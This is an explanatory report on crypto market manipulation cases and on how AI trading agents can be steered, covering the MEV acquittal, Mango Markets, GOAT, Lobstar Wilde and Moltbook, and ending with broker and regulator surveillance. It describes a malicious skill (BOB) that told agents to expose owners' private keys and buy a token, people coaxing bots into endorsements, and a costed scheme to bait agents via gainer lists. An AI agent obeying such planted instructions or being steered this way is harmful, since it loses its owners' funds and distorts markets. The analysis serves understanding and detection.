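Anyone can watch many Ethereum transactions before they go through. Some traders run bots that look for a large pending purchase of a token. The bot buys the token first, lets the purchase push the price up, and sells straight afterwards. This is called sandwich trading, and it makes the original buyer pay more.

In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, set a trap for three of these traders. They ran more than a dozen validators, the computers that take turns adding blocks of transactions to the chain. When the network chose one of theirs to add a block, they announced orders to buy tokens that almost nobody traded. The bots spent about $25 million on those tokens, expecting to sell them to the brothers moments later.

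A bot normally protects itself by bundling its purchase with the victim's transaction and its own sale. Software called MEV-Boost hid the contents of the block until the validator had signed it, so that the validator could not separate the bundled transactions. The brothers submitted an invalid signature, and a bug caused the system to reveal the contents anyway. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, they then replaced their own purchases with sales. The tokens were otherwise traded so little that nearly all the money in the pools must have come from the bots. The brothers took that money out, leaving the bots' owners with tokens they could not sell.

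Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, which requires a deception that matters to the victim, and with related offences. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the jury deliberated for three days in November 2025 without reaching a verdict. At a hearing in early 2026, the defence argued that a pending purchase is not a promise about what else will be in the block, or in what order. Ethereum also had no terms of service. The judge, Jessica Clarke, asked whether the network's penalty for the brothers' invalid signature amounted to a rule, and their lawyer called it a "disincentive".

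Prosecutors countered that the brothers had designed almost every step to trick the bots. The bots' owners testified that they would never have allowed the trades had they known what would happen. Prosecutors also pointed out that MEV-Boost's specifications were meant to stop validators from altering blocks, and that its developers had fixed the bug within a day.

Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report, gives two of her reasons: the trades misrepresented nothing, and the brothers had not made them on a regulated market whose rules forbade such tactics. The invalid signature did contain false information, but Chowdhary (2026) explains in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* that this information did not affect how the system behaved, so the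 brothers had not used it to obtain the block's contents. Clarke stressed that she was not deciding whether they had acted morally or broken some other law.

Prosecutors probably cannot challenge the ruling. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that the government may not appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has deadlocked.

### Avraham Eisenberg and Mango Markets

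Avraham Eisenberg targeted the lending program of Mango Markets, which let customers borrow cryptocurrency against the value of their accounts. Mango calculated that value from prices on several exchanges. In October 2022 Eisenberg used two accounts to sell himself a very large number of futures contracts on Mango's own thinly traded token, MNGO. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that Mango used for its prices, and the token's price rose more than tenfold in about half an hour. One of his accounts was now worth so much on paper that Mango's program let him borrow about $110 million against it, and he withdrew the money. The price then collapsed, and so did the value of his collateral. He later returned about $67 million.

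A jury convicted Eisenberg in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three verdicts in May 2025, for two reasons.

The fraud and manipulation charges failed because prosecutors brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had not been in New York, and WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that nobody claimed Mango or the exchanges were there. To justify trying him there, prosecutors relied on a Manhattan company that had helped one exchange identify the trading, and on a customer in Poughkeepsie who had tried to withdraw MNGO. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that neither was an essential part of what Eisenberg did. The judge therefore did not rule that his trading was lawful. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions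 Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) points out that prosecutors could retry him on those two charges.

Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because Eisenberg had not told Mango anything untrue. Prosecutors argued that by pressing a button marked "borrow", he had implied that he would repay the money and that his collateral was sound. The judge found no evidence that the button carried any obligation, since Mango had no terms of service. The program had measured the collateral's market value itself. Prosecutors appealed, accusing the judge of ignoring critical evidence and reading the law too narrowly, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They can appeal this acquittal because the jury had already found Eisenberg guilty, so a higher court could restore the verdict without another trial. The appeal was still undecided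 when lawyers argued over it at the Peraire-Bueno hearing.

### JELLY and Hyperliquid's vault

On 26 March 2025, a trader used a safety mechanism at the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid to push a losing bet onto other customers. Hyperliquid lets customers make large bets with a small deposit. When losses have nearly used up the deposit, a program closes the bet by trading in the market. If the market has too few orders for that, a vault funded by other customers automatically takes over the bet.

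The trader bet that a small token called JELLY would fall, and used other accounts to bet about the same amount that it would rise. Normally, if the price rose, the gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out. But the trader withdrew most of the deposit behind the bet on a fall, so when the price rose a little, the program had to close that bet. There was nobody to trade with, so the program passed the bet to the vault. If the price rose further, the trader would keep the gains and the vault would bear the losses.

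The bet covered about 400 million tokens, or about 40% of all JELLY, so each one-cent rise in the price cost the vault about $4 million. Buyers on other exchanges drove the price from about one cent to as much as five, and the vault's paper losses passed $10 million. It isn't clear how many of these buyers were working with the trader and how many had simply noticed the vault's losing bet, which anyone could see because Hyperliquid publishes all positions.

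Hyperliquid's validators then voted to remove JELLY from the exchange. They closed every bet at 0.95 cents, far below the market price, which turned the vault's loss into a gain of about $700,000. The trader had deposited roughly $7.2 million and got about $6.3 million out before the exchange restricted the accounts. The program had worked as designed, and the bait failed only because people overruled it. Critics said an exchange that can choose its own closing price is not really decentralised.

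### Bad programs and false signals

Most of the court decisions fit the view that an outsider may exploit a foolish rule by making real trades at her own risk, but may not pretend to want a trade she is trying to avoid. Larsen and Veiby paid for every share they appeared to want, and Eisenberg really bought his MNGO. Coscia and Walter displayed orders they hoped nobody would accept.

The Peraire-Bueno acquittal does not fit, because the brothers never meant their bait purchases to go through. Similar orders for copper futures in Chicago would have come close to the definition of spoofing. Part of the difference is the charge. The law against spoofing covers only exchanges registered with the American futures regulator, so prosecutors had to prove wire fraud instead. But the court that ruled against the JPMorgan traders treated a spoof order as fraud, because placing an order implies a wish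 to trade. Clarke saw no such implication in a pending transaction on Ethereum. The two positions are compatible only if what an order implies depends on the rules and customs of the market where it is placed.

The European decisions conflict more directly. Norway and Britain applied almost identical wording from the same European Union directive, and both the Norwegian judges and the FCA found that the traders had sent false signals. The circumstances that excused Larsen and Veiby also applied to Walter: his gains were small, he did little harm to the wider market, and some professionals saw nothing wrong with his trading. The Norwegian majority gave Larsen and Veiby credit for trading openly, although other traders could see only which broker they used, while the FCA held BrokerTec's anonymity against Walter. The decisions may differ because the Norwegian judges were deciding whether to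 uphold criminal convictions, whereas the FCA was only fining an experienced professional.

The Norwegian majority and the FCA also disagreed about who should bear the cost of a naive program. The majority left it with Timber Hill, which had designed the program and could improve it. The FCA protected dealers whose programs blindly followed the best bid.

Someone who buys a thinly traded stock to attract other people's AI agents could compare herself to Larsen and Veiby, because her purchases would be real and she would lose money if the agents ignored them. But the majority relied heavily on the fact that other traders had not taken the small purchases as evidence of what the shares were worth, and her scheme works only if the agents do take them as evidence. The agents' owners are also in a weaker position than Timber Hill, because most of them did not design the model and cannot know how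 it reacts to a sudden price rise.

### Whether language-model agents are predictable enough

Timber Hill's program responded the same way every time, but the models that Barton and colleagues tested often chose differently when shown the same market again. Someone trying to bait a single agent would often get a different response from the one they expected.

Trading agents can be predictable as a group even when individual agents are not. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a falling price was enough to set off a rush of selling by agents that followed the DeepSeek model, but not by those that followed OpenAI's. An outsider would therefore have to know which models dominate a market, and the next model update might change the behavior she had learned to predict.

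A manipulator may be able to predict agents' purchases more reliably from what their software displays than from the model's judgement. Barton and colleagues' agents favoured tokens that their software listed among the day's biggest gainers, so someone who pushed a token onto the list could expect more agents to buy it. In a pool with $100,000 on the dollar side, buying about $9,500 of a token raises its price by 20%, which might be enough to get it listed on a quiet day. If agents then spent $10,000 on the token, the manipulator could sell for a gain of about $1,700, less nearly $500 in fees at the contest's rate of 2.3%. If no agents bought, she could sell straight back and lose only about $440 in fees. As long as nobody else traded in the meantime, she would make money on average if the bait worked a little more than one time in four. No published experiment has measured how often it would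 work.

Real contests have made some agents easy to watch. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded $10,000 of real money on Hyperliquid. The public could see their positions, explanations and planned exit prices. The models showed some consistent habits, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely betting that a price would fall and Qwen3 Max tending to take the largest positions. GPT-5 lost more than 60% of its money, but borrowing and frequent trading can cause such losses without manipulation. The models traded only bitcoin and five other major cryptocurrencies, so moving the price would have cost far more than anyone could have won from them. The customer-funded agents that Barton and colleagues studied were more exposed, since anyone could see each purchase they made in the pools for their joke tokens.

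An agent becomes much more predictable once it has placed a standing order. Many traders use a stop-loss, an instruction to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. A model may choose that level unpredictably, but ordinary software then carries out the sale, much as Timber Hill's program moved its prices. A bet made with borrowed money is similarly predictable, because the exchange will close it at a price that others can often calculate. In a thin market, an outsider who can see many such levels close together could push the price down to them, let the automatic sales take it lower, and then buy.

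Brokerage positions are private, so an outsider cannot see the price at which a Robinhood customer's agent would sell. But she can connect the same model to her own account, show it a share that has just jumped 20%, and count how often it buys.

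## Tokens whose price depends on an AI agent

An agent token is a crypto token that appeals to buyers because of its link to a particular AI agent. DRB, the token that Grok named, was one. Most of these tokens give their holders no claim on anything, so their prices depend almost entirely on how much attention the agent attracts. Patlan and colleagues list peak total values of $2.59 billion for the token linked to ElizaOS, $650 million for one called Zerebro and $368 million for Game by Virtuals.

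An agent's own posts are news about its token, and many agents reply to strangers. An outsider can therefore move the token's price by getting the agent to praise it, without having to invent news as they would to mislead investors about a mining company. This can work even if the agent never trades and every buyer is human. The outsider can profit in the same way as from steering, but this is not steering because the agent places no order.

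The pool where an agent token trades is often tiny compared with the token's market capitalisation, which websites usually calculate by multiplying the latest price by the number of tokens. Suppose a billion tokens exist and the latest price is half a cent, giving a market capitalisation of $5 million, but the pool holds only $60,000 on the dollar side. Someone who buys $6,000 worth of tokens from the pool raises the price by 21% and the market capitalisation by more than $1 million.

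The agent's wallet may also hold much of the supply, often because promoters have given it tokens. If this agent held 5%, its tokens would be worth $250,000 at the latest price. If it sold them all to the pool, it would receive about $48,000 and push the price down by 96%. The value of other holders' tokens therefore depends on what the agent does with its own tokens as well as on what it posts.

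### How Truth Terminal came to promote GOAT

In March 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, set up an experiment called Infinite Backrooms, in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talked to each other endlessly. In one conversation they invented a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene image notorious on the early internet. Ayrey then trained a version of Meta's Llama model on conversations like this one, named it Truth Terminal and gave it an X account in June. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to support it, which made it much better known.

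On the evening of 10 October, Truth Terminal posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. The essay *Truth Terminal* reports that about an hour later, an X user showed the bot a newly created token of that name, GOAT for short. Two hours after that, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token and would buy some. The bot posted its endorsement 12 minutes later.

Nobody has publicly identified GOAT's creator. *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (CoinDesk, 2024) reports that the token cost less than $2 to make on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a token. Ayrey denied any part in it, though *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) notes that he had signalled in August that he meant to do something similar.

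GOAT's market capitalisation was about $1.8 million before the bot began posting about it, and it reached $300 million by 16 October. Someone who held $1,000 of GOAT before the endorsement had about $167,000 on paper five days later. Some of these early holders had sought the endorsement by constantly tagging the bot until it took up the subject, according to CoinDesk. Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, also reports that traders who owned GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it to draw attention to their investment.

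Truth Terminal received its GOAT tokens as gifts after it posted a wallet address at an X user's invitation. By 25 October it held about 1.93 million tokens and Ayrey held 1.25 million. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* put their combined share at 0.3% of the supply, all of it gifted, and found that the ten largest holders owned about 10%. Those figures make it less likely that a few insiders controlled the market, although one person can spread tokens across many wallets.

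The price also reacted to doubts about the bot. According to Lazar, GOAT had reached 52 cents when someone spotted a spelling mistake in a post and concluded that a person must have written it. The price plunged, then recovered to 85 cents. The inference was weak, because language models do make spelling mistakes. But buyers were paying for the idea that an AI had chosen the token, so doubts about that were bad news, much like a rumour that a company had invented its profits.

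GOAT's market capitalisation peaked at about $1.3 billion in November 2024. By the following March it had lost more than 90% of that.

### How much of Truth Terminal was Ayrey

Accounts differ on how independent the bot was. Squiffs says that AI entirely controlled the bot's X profile, and The Information reports that the bot promoted GOAT without prompting from Ayrey. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the question Ayrey asked 12 minutes before the endorsement. CoinDesk notes that Ayrey approved posts before they appeared, though he maintained that the thinking and the replies were the bot's own. Lazar adds that Ayrey chose which posts the bot answered and filtered out racist material.

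In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey described picking among branches of the model's output, having it continue from the ones he liked, and working towards whatever was most novel. A person can shape a message a great deal this way without writing any of it. If a model gives ten answers to a question about a token and only one endorses it, whoever publishes that one has decided that the message will be an endorsement.

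Ayrey also controlled the bot's money. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them its funds, which Lazar calls pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey. Bankr's bot, by contrast, sent Grok's tokens away because of a post.

Outsiders could still influence what Truth Terminal wrote. The essay *Truth Terminal* reports that on 21 October the bot briefly endorsed a token called Russell, whose price rose 30% within hours. According to the online magazine Pirate Wires, the bot once posted about a token because someone had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Neither account identifies who owned these tokens before the posts or sold them afterwards.

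Scammers and fans made thousands of tokens in the bot's honour and sent it some of them. Such a gift costs a promoter almost nothing, since he created the tokens himself, and everyone can see it in the bot's wallet. It also gives the bot's operator a financial interest in the price. Ayrey said he deliberately kept his holding of GOAT small for this reason. By December 2024 the bot's portfolio was quoted at $37.5 million, according to Patlan and colleagues, and Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reported that another memecoin had overtaken GOAT in the bot's wallet. Fartcoin, which also took its name from the bot's posts, reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025. Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce the bot's dealings with crypto accounts.

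### The hijacking of Ayrey's account

In late October 2024, hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a token called Infinite Backrooms (IB), named after his experiment. *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token* (Thuo, 2024) attributes the takeover to a SIM swap, in which criminals get a phone company to move a victim's number to their own phone so that they receive the victim's login codes.

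IB's market capitalisation reached $25 million before the price fell 98%. The hackers made about $600,000. Ayrey later blamed a man in Australia, who he said had gambled the money away in online casinos.

In this pump-and-dump, the hackers impersonated a person whom buyers associated with an AI agent, but did not influence Truth Terminal or any other agent. The post came from the person's real account, so a buyer who checked the account's name would have found nothing wrong.

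### Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift

In February 2026 Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and a wallet containing about $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. He told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and the agent's wallet came to hold 5% of the supply.

Rabbit's *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* recounts that on 22 February an X user known as Treasure David asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $300, for a medical expense. He said that his uncle had tetanus, and he included his wallet address. Instead of SOL, the agent sent him its entire holding of LOBSTAR, 52.4 million tokens.

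Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that the agent sent 1,000 times as many tokens as intended. In a post that ForkLog reproduces, the agent joked that it had meant to send four dollars. But a thousandth of its holding was worth a few hundred dollars, much closer to the 4 SOL a man had asked for.

The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the accident to a crash. The agent kept its wallet but lost its record of the tokens already in it, so it mistook its whole balance for tokens it had just bought. A stranger had persuaded the agent to make a gift, but he seems to have had nothing to do with its size.

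Reports of the gift's value range from about $250,000 to about $440,000 (Chloe, 2026). The lower figure is the agent's own, and Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) repeats it. These values imply prices of about 0.48 and 0.84 cents per token. Both could be right, because the price was changing quickly.

The recipient got much less. COIN360 reports that he sold everything within about 15 minutes for roughly $50,000, or a tenth of a cent per token. In a constant-product pool with y dollars in it, someone who sells tokens with a quoted value of V receives

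V / (1 + V/y)

before fees. For a sale to bring in $50,000, y must be about $62,500 if V is $250,000, and about $56,000 if V is $440,000. Either way, a pool of around $60,000 would explain the shortfall, assuming that he used only one pool and nobody else traded in the meantime.

LOBSTAR rose 190%, from 0.38 cents to 1.1 cents, as the story spread. The agent had just given away everything it held, but buyers valued the publicity more than they would have valued competence. The agent kept offering people smaller token rewards. Someone could have profited by buying LOBSTAR and then provoking a spectacular mistake, but no account of the episode suggests that anyone did. The plan would also have been risky, since AIXBT's token fell after the theft from that agent.

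### MOLT and the agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, which Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post and people are supposed only to read. A token called MOLT launched alongside it and rose by more than 1,800% within 24 hours. The rise accelerated after Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on X, which suggests that people were buying the token. Reports of the surge don't identify any agents among the buyers.

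Moltbook gave promoters a way to reach many agents. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* explains that an owner signs an agent up by adding a recurring task to fetch the latest posts, typically every 30 minutes to four hours. A post that recommended a token could therefore reach thousands of agents in an afternoon. But their purchases would be spread over several hours, which would limit the rise in the token's price.

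Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) mentions crypto scams among the posts of the first days. *When Agents Talk* (2026) later classed 18% of the posts it examined as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That category includes attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to install untrusted software, so the figure doesn't measure how many posts promoted tokens.

The number of agents on Moltbook is a poor guide to how many separate buyers a promoter could have reached. In February the security company Wiz found that the site's 1.5 million agents belonged to only 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. Moltbook at first could not check whether a poster was an AI, and an unsecured database let outsiders take control of any agent's account, so one person might have been behind many of the accounts praising a token.

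### BOB, a token that agents were told to buy

One campaign on Moltbook tried to get agents to place induced orders for a token called BOB. Somalkar and Regalado (2026), in *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook*, traced it to somebody who posed as an agent called BobVonNeumann and promoted a skill, a package of instructions that an agent can install to learn a new kind of task. The skill was supposed to give agents access to a marketplace for online services, but in fact it told them to store their owners' private keys unprotected, buy BOB, and send all payments through servers that the promoter controlled.

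There is little sign that many bought BOB. When Somalkar and Regalado published their findings, it had a market capitalisation of about $2,400. Pump.fun starts each new token at about 28 SOL, which was then worth a little over $2,000. BOB's price was therefore about what it would have been if nobody had ever bought any, or if every buyer had since sold. The token was also created in December 2024, more than a year before Moltbook opened.

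In SecurityWeek's *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack*, Regalado says the compromise spread from agent to agent without further human involvement. Neither he nor Somalkar says how many agents were affected or how much was lost. The exposed keys were probably worth more to the promoter than the purchases.

### Whether agents did the buying

People may have done most of the buying in all these episodes, with the agents serving as mascots. This is very likely true of GOAT, because Truth Terminal could not trade without Ayrey and few other agents controlled wallets in October 2024. Lazar gives part of the credit to swarms of bots on X that spot popular jokes and promote tokens named after them. He also assumes that trading bots on Telegram joined in, but those are mostly simple programs that carry out their owners' orders quickly.

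The sceptic's case is weaker for 2026. A blockchain records which wallet bought a token, but not whether a person or a model chose the trade, so agents may have bought MOLT or LOBSTAR without anyone noticing. Agents can crowd into a token, as they did with FEET, though nobody is known to have deliberately caused it. An agent that searches X for promising tokens might treat a famous bot's endorsement as evidence. An outsider who got the bot to endorse a token could then cause many other agents to buy it, but no published case shows this happening.

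The evidence supports the claim that people who own a token can get a popular bot to advertise it, with the approval of the bot's creator, and that other people will buy it. The essay *Truth Terminal* goes further than this evidence when it concludes from GOAT that AI can successfully manipulate markets. GOAT and Russell were both cases of promotion. The IB scheme was manipulation through a person's stolen account, Lobstar Wilde's gift was an error, and MOLT was speculation. Only BOB's promoter is known to have tried to steer agents into buying, and this apparently didn't move the price.

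| Token | Who influenced the agent | Did the agent trade? | Did the price move? | Who gained | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | Token holders and Ayrey | No, it received gifts | Up about 167-fold in five days | Early holders who sold in time | Good on timing, poor on who bought |
| Russell | Unknown | No trade reported | Up 30% within hours | Unknown | Weak: one essay |
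| IB | Nobody: hackers posted as Ayrey | No | Market capitalisation reached $25 million, then price fell 98% | The hackers, about $600,000 | Fair: press reports and Ayrey's account |
| LOBSTAR | A stranger asking for money | No, it gave its tokens away | Up 190% after the publicity | The stranger, about $50,000 | Good on the transfer, weaker on its cause |
| MOLT | Nobody identified | No trades identified | Up more than 1,800% in a day | Unknown | Good on the price, none on agents' purchases |
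| BOB | A person posing as an agent | Unknown | No sign of it | Unknown | Good on the instructions, none on purchases |

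## What surveillance and trading controls can see and stop

An American stockbroker knows who owns the account behind a trade, which a blockchain does not record. Robinhood also knows whether the order came through its separate account for agents. But brokers, and the regulators who might examine the order later, often have no copy of the post or article that led the agent to trade.

### The broker's checks before an order

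Suppose one of the 200 agents in the mining example orders 1,500 shares at 20 cents each, for $300, and the shares trade on an exchange. Under Rule 15c3-5, a broker with direct access to an exchange must check each order automatically before sending it. Many retail brokers pass orders to a wholesale dealer, which checks any order it sends on to an exchange.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) is largely about limiting financial risk. It requires brokers to reject orders that exceed a customer's credit, repeat an earlier order by mistake, or have an implausible price or size. These checks would stop a faulty program from ordering ten million shares, but a $300 order from an account holding $1,500 passes them all. The broker records the order, the account and the time, but doesn't have to find out why the customer wants the shares.

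The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. The 2026 edition of FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) recommends extra checks, such as comparing an order with the stock's average daily volume or estimating the order's effect on the price, particularly for thinly traded stocks. These checks help against one large order but can miss many small ones. If the mining shares normally trade $50,000 a day and the broker rejects any order above 1% of that, the limit is $500. All 200 orders pass, although they total $60,000, more than a normal day's trading.

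To stop manipulation through other people's AI agents, a broker would have to add up purchases by unrelated customers. FINRA recommends tracking the combined effect when a firm splits one large order into pieces, but does not suggest doing so for orders from unrelated customers.

### The broker's review after the trade

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires brokers to supervise their business and to have a process for spotting manipulative trades. The specific review FINRA describes covers trading by the firm and its staff, but FINRA has also criticised firms for monitoring customers poorly. Some set their alert thresholds too high or too low, and others failed to look for patterns over several days or across customers.

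Typical alerts flag spoofing, trades between related accounts, or purchases that push up the closing price. A steered agent buys some shares and keeps them, which fits none of these patterns. If an employee asks about the purchase, the owner will probably confirm that the agent was allowed to make it.

How the agent connects determines what else the broker can check. A broker that runs an agent inside its own app can save the customer's instructions, the model's explanation and the articles it retrieved. When a customer connects an outside agent, the broker receives the agent's orders and requests for quotes, but the conversation and the web pages the agent read stay with the AI company or on the customer's computer. A page may have changed or disappeared by the time an investigator asks for these records. The attacker in the Bankr case deleted the message that started the transfer.

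### Price bands and pauses

The price band that can trigger a trading pause is 5% for large American stocks, generally 10% for smaller companies' shares above $3, and 20% for their shares between 75 cents and $3. Below 75 cents, it is 75% of the price or 15 cents, whichever is less, so the mining shares could rise from 20 to 35 cents within minutes without a pause. The speculator sold hers at an average of 30 cents. The band also moves up as the average price rises, so slower buying can push the price further without a pause, just as slower selling did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

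A trading pause normally lasts at least five minutes, which gives people time to check the news, but an agent that rereads the same false report may still buy. Exchanges can also halt a stock while a company responds to a rumour, as Nasdaq did with Emulex, but only after somebody notices a problem.

These bands apply only to exchange-listed shares during regular trading hours. Many 20-cent stocks are not listed on an exchange. Overnight markets set their own bands, and FINRA tells brokers to watch for trades that seem meant to shift them. Overnight trading is about to expand. FINRA's *Notices* lists longer operating hours for its trade-reporting systems from 6 December 2026, to support trading 23 hours a day, five days a week.

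### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American brokers and exchanges send a record of every stock and options order to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The records cover each order from the moment a broker receives it, through any changes, until it is canceled or executed. The SEC says that tracing activity across several markets was slow and prone to error before CAT. Now an investigator can see the agents' purchases at one broker alongside the speculator's sales at another.

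The database contains orders but not the news or instructions behind them. Since January 2026, brokers have not had to report customers' names, addresses, birth years or tax numbers to it, and its operator must delete those it already holds (PolicyRisk, *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy*). Each customer still has a coded identifier, so an investigator can see that the same person bought on Monday and sold on Tuesday, but has to ask a broker who it was. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, wants a single secure system for such requests.

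The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) may not survive in its present form. Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* reports that its yearly cost has grown from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million, and that in April the SEC asked the public whether to abolish it. In August, SEC chair Paul Atkins said the agency would restructure CAT and rescind the 2012 rule that created it (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). Without a shared record, the two halves of a steering scheme would be harder to connect, because each broker sees only its own customers.

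FINRA searches trading data from many markets for suspicious patterns. After an unexplained jump in the mining shares, its analysts could list everyone who bought shortly before the jump and sold during it. The speculator would be on that list, but so would other sellers who may just have been lucky.

### What could expose a steering scheme

Investigators often start with a suspicious sign in a single account, such as an unfamiliar login before a purchase or thousands of large orders that the trader cancelled. Steering other people's agents leaves neither of these signs. The agents' orders are genuine, and their owners don't know one another. The speculator makes one $10,000 purchase and sells at a profit, as many investors do every day.

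Regulators have experience with similar schemes. FINRA describes fraudsters who invite people into investment clubs on social media and tell them when to buy a small company's shares and at what price. The victims place real orders from their own accounts, much as steered agents do. FINRA noticed that these purchases often coincide with sales by accounts that foreign fraudsters appear to control. Before the price rises, accounts held in other people's names may transfer their shares to a foreign account that ends up with much of the available supply. FINRA has seen more of these schemes begin months after a company first sells shares to the public. In October 2025, it opened a targeted review of how brokers handle share sales by small foreign companies.

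The victims in these cases can show investigators the messages that told them to buy, but the owner of a steered agent may not know what it read.

Early buying is still a useful clue. At 20 cents, the speculator's 50,000 shares are a fifth of a normal day's trading in the example, which would stand out if she bought them all at once. She could avoid this by buying over several weeks, but then she would have to plan the scheme earlier and risk the price falling before her report appeared.

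Repeating the scheme would expose her more reliably. Suppose that one customer in a thousand buys a given obscure stock in the week before a false report about it. Among ten million customers, about 10,000 would do so by chance before one such report, ten before two reports, and probably nobody before three. This assumes that the purchases are independent, but people who like tiny companies tend to buy many of them. She would also be harder to find if she used a different person's account each time.

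A sudden burst of similar orders is another sign, particularly if it follows a single post. True news also causes bursts, so investigators would need to check whether the post was false and who had bought beforehand. A broker might have warning before the orders arrive, because its own logs will show whether hundreds of agents have requested quotes for the same obscure company within a few minutes.

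Those logs are most useful when they pair each customer's instruction with the agent's action. If one customer asked for mining shares, another for steady savings and a third for technology companies, but all their agents bought the same stock within ten minutes, something the agents read probably prompted the purchases. The agents may have named the source in their explanations. With outside agents, the broker would have to get the instructions and explanations from customers or AI companies, who may already have deleted them.

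Combining evidence from several brokers would also help. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose that regulators run their own AI agents on anonymised data from many firms to look for manipulation that no single firm could see. This is only a design. It would help with steering if the shared data included what the trading agents had read, but firms may be reluctant to share that because it could reveal customers' plans and private messages.

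### FINRA's guidance on agents

In the generative AI chapter of its 2026 report, FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user authorised, or reason in ways that are hard to reconstruct. It suggests that firms save prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, track what agents do, and have people review the results. These records would be a good start for an investigation into steering.

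FINRA's advice is for brokers that use AI in their own business. It doesn't address customers who connect outside agents, or third parties who plant text for those agents to read. Its warning about agents exceeding their authority also doesn't quite fit an agent that buys mining shares because of a false report, since that agent may stay entirely within its owner's instructions. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) says FINRA warned that similar agents could move markets together, but FINRA's chapter contains no such warning.

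FINRA has added little since. On 27 January it published further observations on agents, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). The post, Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists the kinds of agent that brokers are exploring, including some that execute trades and others that look for manipulation, but it creates no new requirements. None of the regulatory notices that FINRA had listed for 2026 by 1 December mentions AI agents in its title.

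### European duties

The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading (RTS 6) are more specific than the American rule on checks before an order. Firms that trade by algorithm must limit prices, order values, order volumes and the number of messages they send. They must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. They must also run automated surveillance for manipulation, covering their clients' trading as well as their own. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) notes that RTS 6 also deals with replaying order data, which lets investigators reconstruct what happened.

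It is less clear that RTS 6 covers a broker that merely accepts orders from a customer's agent, since the broker could argue that the algorithm isn't its own. The German broker Scalable Capital already lets outside AI assistants initiate trades on its platform, according to The News International.

Article 16 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires exchanges and firms that professionally arrange or execute trades to look for suspicious orders, including ones that never led to a trade. This applies whether or not an algorithm is involved. Once they reasonably suspect manipulation, they must tell the national regulator without delay. American brokers must also send suspicious activity reports to the Treasury, but generally only for transactions of at least $5,000 and usually within 30 days of noticing them. The speculator's $10,000 purchase would meet that threshold, but one agent's $300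 purchase would not.

European firms have the same trouble as American ones recognizing manipulation when each sees only half of the trading. The agents' broker sees a burst of purchases, the speculator's broker sees a well-timed sale, and each may decide that what it saw isn't suspicious enough to report. European firms also report completed trades to regulators, with a code for any algorithm inside the firm that chose the trade. That code wouldn't identify a customer's own agent or show what the agent had read.

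### Decentralised exchanges

Anyone can reconstruct the trading in an automated market maker, because the blockchain shows which wallets held a token before a post appeared, which bought it afterwards and which sold to them. Barton and colleagues used these records to count the agents that rushed to buy FEET, which no member of the public could do for agents at Robinhood. But a manipulator can also use the blockchain records to watch the agents and choose when to sell.

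Blockchain wallets don't show their owners' names, and one person can create hundreds. Analysts can sometimes link wallets by tracing where their money came from, and may learn a name if the owner moves the money to an exchange that checks customers' identities. The text planted to manipulate AI agents is usually not on the blockchain, so investigators have to find it elsewhere.

More importantly, often nobody is required to investigate. The program behind the pool can't flag a suspicious order or pause trading unless its developers built in a way to do so. Hyperliquid's validators did intervene during the JELLY episode, but they were protecting the exchange's own vault. The EU requires crypto firms to report suspected market abuse, but its crypto rules don't cover fully decentralised services with no intermediary.

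### Limits on what agents can buy

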